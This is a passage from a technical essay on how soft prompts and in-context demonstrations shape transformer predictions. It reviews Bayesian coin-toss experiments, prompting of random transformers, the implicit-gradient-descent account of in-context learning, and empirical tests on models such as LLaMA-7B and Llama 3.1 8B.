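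If a soft prompt only put the model into a state that some toss sequence could also produce, the evidence account could treat it as a compact substitute for demonstrations. But a state that no toss sequence can produce has no equivalent set of demonstrations. The Bayesian theory describes what the network does with contexts like those it was trained on, and it doesn't predict what the network does with other inputs.

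Genewein and colleagues also tested untrained networks, leaving all the weights at their random starting values and training only a soft prompt. The transformer predicted nearly optimally both for coins of any bias and for the two-coin mixture. No other prefix method worked. An untrained network has learned nothing about coins, so the soft prompt can't be supplying evidence to a learned predictor. The two-peak problem comes from the prior that a network acquires in training, so it isn't a general barrier to soft prompts.

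These results count against the idea that soft prompts act only at the readout. A random network has no existing prediction to align with the output layer, so the prompt has to help create one. The untrained transformer may already provide useful information, because its attention is likely to be fairly even, and an even average over past tosses contains the proportion of heads. In the formula above, a prefix with P = 2 and v = 0.5 turns this average into (1 + h)/(2 + n), the optimal prediction for a coin of unknown bias. An LSTM has no such average built in, which may be why soft prompts had very little effect on the untrained LSTM. Averaging can't be the whole mechanism, though, because an exact average would work at any length, and the prompted transformer deteriorated quickly beyond the 50 tosses used in tuning.

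The coin task also has no counterpart to the sentence-level state. The network receives every toss as an input and makes a prediction at each one, so there are no separate content tokens whose encoding could stay the same. The network has only one layer, so it has no middle layers. The results show that soft prompts can shape the computation before the output layer, but they do not show where this happens in a model with 32 layers.

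Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that the untrained case isn't a peculiarity of coins. They take one softmax attention layer with random weights and construct a soft prompt that makes it approximate any reasonably smooth function f. Each vector in the prompt stores one sample of the function, an input xᵢ with its output yᵢ. Hsu and Lai choose the vector so that a query x attends to it in proportion to

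exp( −‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2b² )

where b sets how quickly attention falls off with distance. The layer's output is then an average of the stored outputs, weighted towards the samples nearest the query. Suppose two vectors store the samples f(0) = 10 and f(1) = 20, and b is 0.5. A query at 0.25 gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.32, and the output is about 12.7.

For each vector, these requirements form a small set of linear equations. If the vectors have enough entries and the model's weights are random, the equations have a solution with probability one. The query also attends to itself, which would distort the average. Hsu and Lai suppress this distortion by adding a constant β to the attention scores of all the prompt vectors, which multiplies their attention weights by e^β. This is the same technique as using a large P in the coin example.

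The construction requires a long prompt. For functions with a limited slope, halving the mean squared error takes roughly 2.8 times as many vectors if the input has one dimension, and 64 times as many if it has ten. The vectors also have to grow in size. The construction calculates them directly from the weights, so it doesn't show that gradient descent would find them.

Hsu and Lai's soft prompt is in one sense a set of demonstrations, since every vector holds an input-output pair. It differs from ordinary demonstrations because its encoding is fitted to the weights of one network. The distinction between evidence and optimised input is therefore less clear than the coin experiments suggest.

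### Demonstrations as implicit gradient descent

A rival theory holds that demonstrations also work by gradient descent, performed during the forward pass. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning and reports that it behaves much like explicit fine-tuning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest construction of this process.

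Take a linear model y = Wx that starts at W = 0, and N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate η, changes the prediction for a new input x to

(η / N) · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention head without softmax makes the same prediction as a linear model after one gradient step from W = 0 if its keys are the xᵢ, its query is x, and its values are the yᵢ scaled by η/N. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.4, the gradient step raises W to 2, so the linear model predicts 2 · 3 = 6 for x = 3. The attention head multiplies each label by the product of its input and the query, then scales the sum by η/N = 0.2, which gives 0.2 · (2 · 3 + 4 · 6) = 6.

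The construction proves that attention without a softmax can carry out gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single layers of this kind on random regression problems, and the trained layers performed identically to one gradient step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that such a layer can't do better than one step. These results don't establish that a model trained on ordinary text does the same, and von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. A 2026 review, *High-Dimensional Statistics*, still calls the idea that each layer performs one gradient step a debated hypothesis.

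Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a more general result that includes the softmax. Let a be the attention output at one token without the context, a + δ the output with it, and W the first matrix of the MLP that follows. Removing the context and changing W to

W + Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖²

leaves the input to the rest of the MLP unchanged, because multiplying the new matrix by a gives Wa + Wδ. (This is the version without residual connections.) Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to every position and layer and confirm it on a small regression model. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for the architecture of Google's Gemma models.

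In this sense, a context is equivalent to a change of weights, though the change is different for every token. The equivalence holds for any context and any weights, even random ones, so a soft prompt or a page from a cookbook also has an equivalent weight change. Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of added changes can be written as gradient steps on some loss. The formula therefore can't show that demonstrations make a model learn. Showing that would require proving that the loss is related to the task, which they do only for linear attention with specially chosen weights.

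### Tests on real language models

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that real language models do not resemble von Oswald and colleagues' construction. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, over 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, whereas LLaMA's actual matrices are far less sparse. The construction also builds the scaling factor η/N into the weights, although N, the number of demonstrations, varies from prompt to prompt.

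Another objection is that a language model's answers can change a lot when its demonstrations are reordered, whereas a gradient step on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order. Updating on one example at a time does depend on order, but Shen and colleagues found that it was still much less sensitive than in-context learning. This difference rules out an exact equivalence with the versions of gradient descent they tested, but it doesn't rule out a process that resembles gradient descent and gives recent examples more weight.

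They also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same few demonstrations they put in its context, and compared the ten most probable next tokens from each method. These overlapped less than the top tokens from two orderings of the same demonstrations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the top tokens from differently fine-tuned versions of the model also mostly overlapped little, and because fine-tuning ran for 200 passes through the data, while the theory predicts at most a few dozen steps, one per layer.

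Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) re-examined Dai and colleagues' evidence in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. That evidence includes the cosine similarity between the changes that demonstrations and fine-tuning make to the attention outputs. Dai and colleagues rescaled the outputs before subtracting them, and Deutch and colleagues show that this can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. Without the rescaling, a trained model with 1.3 billion weights scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five datasets, and the same network with random weights, which can't learn from demonstrations, scored between 0.04 and 0.18.

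The results for changes in attention patterns are less one-sided than their summary suggests. The trained model scored clearly higher on some datasets, with 0.31 against 0.05 on one set of film reviews, so some resemblance may be real.

Deutch and colleagues also identify a structural difference, which they call layer causality. Demonstrations can change a layer only through the layers below it, whereas the change from fine-tuning depends on the error signal from the layers above. When they replaced ordinary fine-tuning with a version that trains each layer on its own prediction, the average similarity of the attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

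Soft prompts are on the fine-tuning side of this divide, because training can adjust their vectors to suit how later layers, such as layer 30, process them. A demonstration's hidden states at a given layer depend only on the text and the earlier layers.

If demonstrations worked by gradient descent on the correct answers, they should resemble training on those answers more than they do. A gradient step depends on the labels, but the peak in sentence-level capacity near layer 12 hardly does, and soft prompts trained on the labels don't produce it. Demonstrations could still work by gradient descent, because gradient descent on an implicit model inside the network could have different effects from gradient descent on a prompt. Even so, calling both methods "gradient descent" explains little about what they share.

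Similar answers don't show that two methods work the same way either. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning behaves like classifiers trained by gradient descent, and also like nearest-neighbour classifiers, which look up the most similar examples. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model may instead recognise the task from the demonstrations and apply what it already knows.

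### Do language models update like the coin predictor?

Small transformers can come very close to the Bayesian ideal. In the regression experiments of *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), their average gap from it was below 0.01. Language models approximate the ideal less closely.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave coin tosses to models including Llama 3.1 8B. With no tosses in the context, every model favoured heads. Three tosses improved the predictions considerably, but even 100 didn't bring them fully to the right value. In a test where the bias changed halfway from 0.75 to 0.25, the predictions fitted a version of Bayes' rule that discounts old tosses. At each step, it multiplies the counts of heads and tails by a factor γ below 1 before adding the new toss. With γ = 0.9, for example, the total count levels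 off at 10, so the demonstrations never carry more weight than ten tosses, however many there are. Discounting is sensible if the coin's bias may change.

Stating the coin's bias in words worked much less well than giving examples, even though a sentence could in principle convey a bias of 0.2, or even a choice between two coins, without the limits that apply to six tosses. The base models mostly kept giving heads a probability of about 60 to 80%, regardless of the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%.

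*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights on sequences of 100 tosses. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently overshot towards 0 or 1, so greater size didn't simply bring models closer to the ideal.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a stricter test. A Bayesian predictor's next prediction must, on average, equal its current one. Suppose it gives heads a probability of 0.25 after one head in six tosses. The next toss will raise this to 0.333 with probability 0.25 or lower it to 0.222 with probability 0.75, and the weighted average is again 0.25. Language models violated this condition in the experiments, so Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. Gupta and colleagues' conclusion is milder because they ask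 only whether the predictions move roughly as Bayes' rule would move them. Both conclusions can be right, because demonstrations can shift a language model's predictions in the direction that evidence would without shifting them by exactly the amount Bayes' rule requires.

The coin results for soft prompts carry over less directly to large models. Their advantage over real prefixes may depend on the toy networks having two tokens but 128-dimensional embeddings, which meant that a prefix built by mixing the two tokens could reach only a tiny part of the embedding space. Genewein and colleagues note that large models usually have more tokens than embedding dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, so weighted mixtures of tokens could probably reach almost any vector. The advantage over actual token sequences is more likely to hold in large models, because a written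 prompt can't use mixtures.

The failure on two coins is the hardest result to extend to language models, because nobody knows a language model's prior or what would count as a new task for it. Soft prompts produce large gains in reasoning models, but those models may already have had the necessary skills, so the gains don't show whether the same limit applies. A direct test would be to train a soft prompt for Llama on tosses from the two-coin mixture and compare it with a LoRA. If the soft prompt also reached the optimum, the limit would be specific to networks trained only on coins of every bias.
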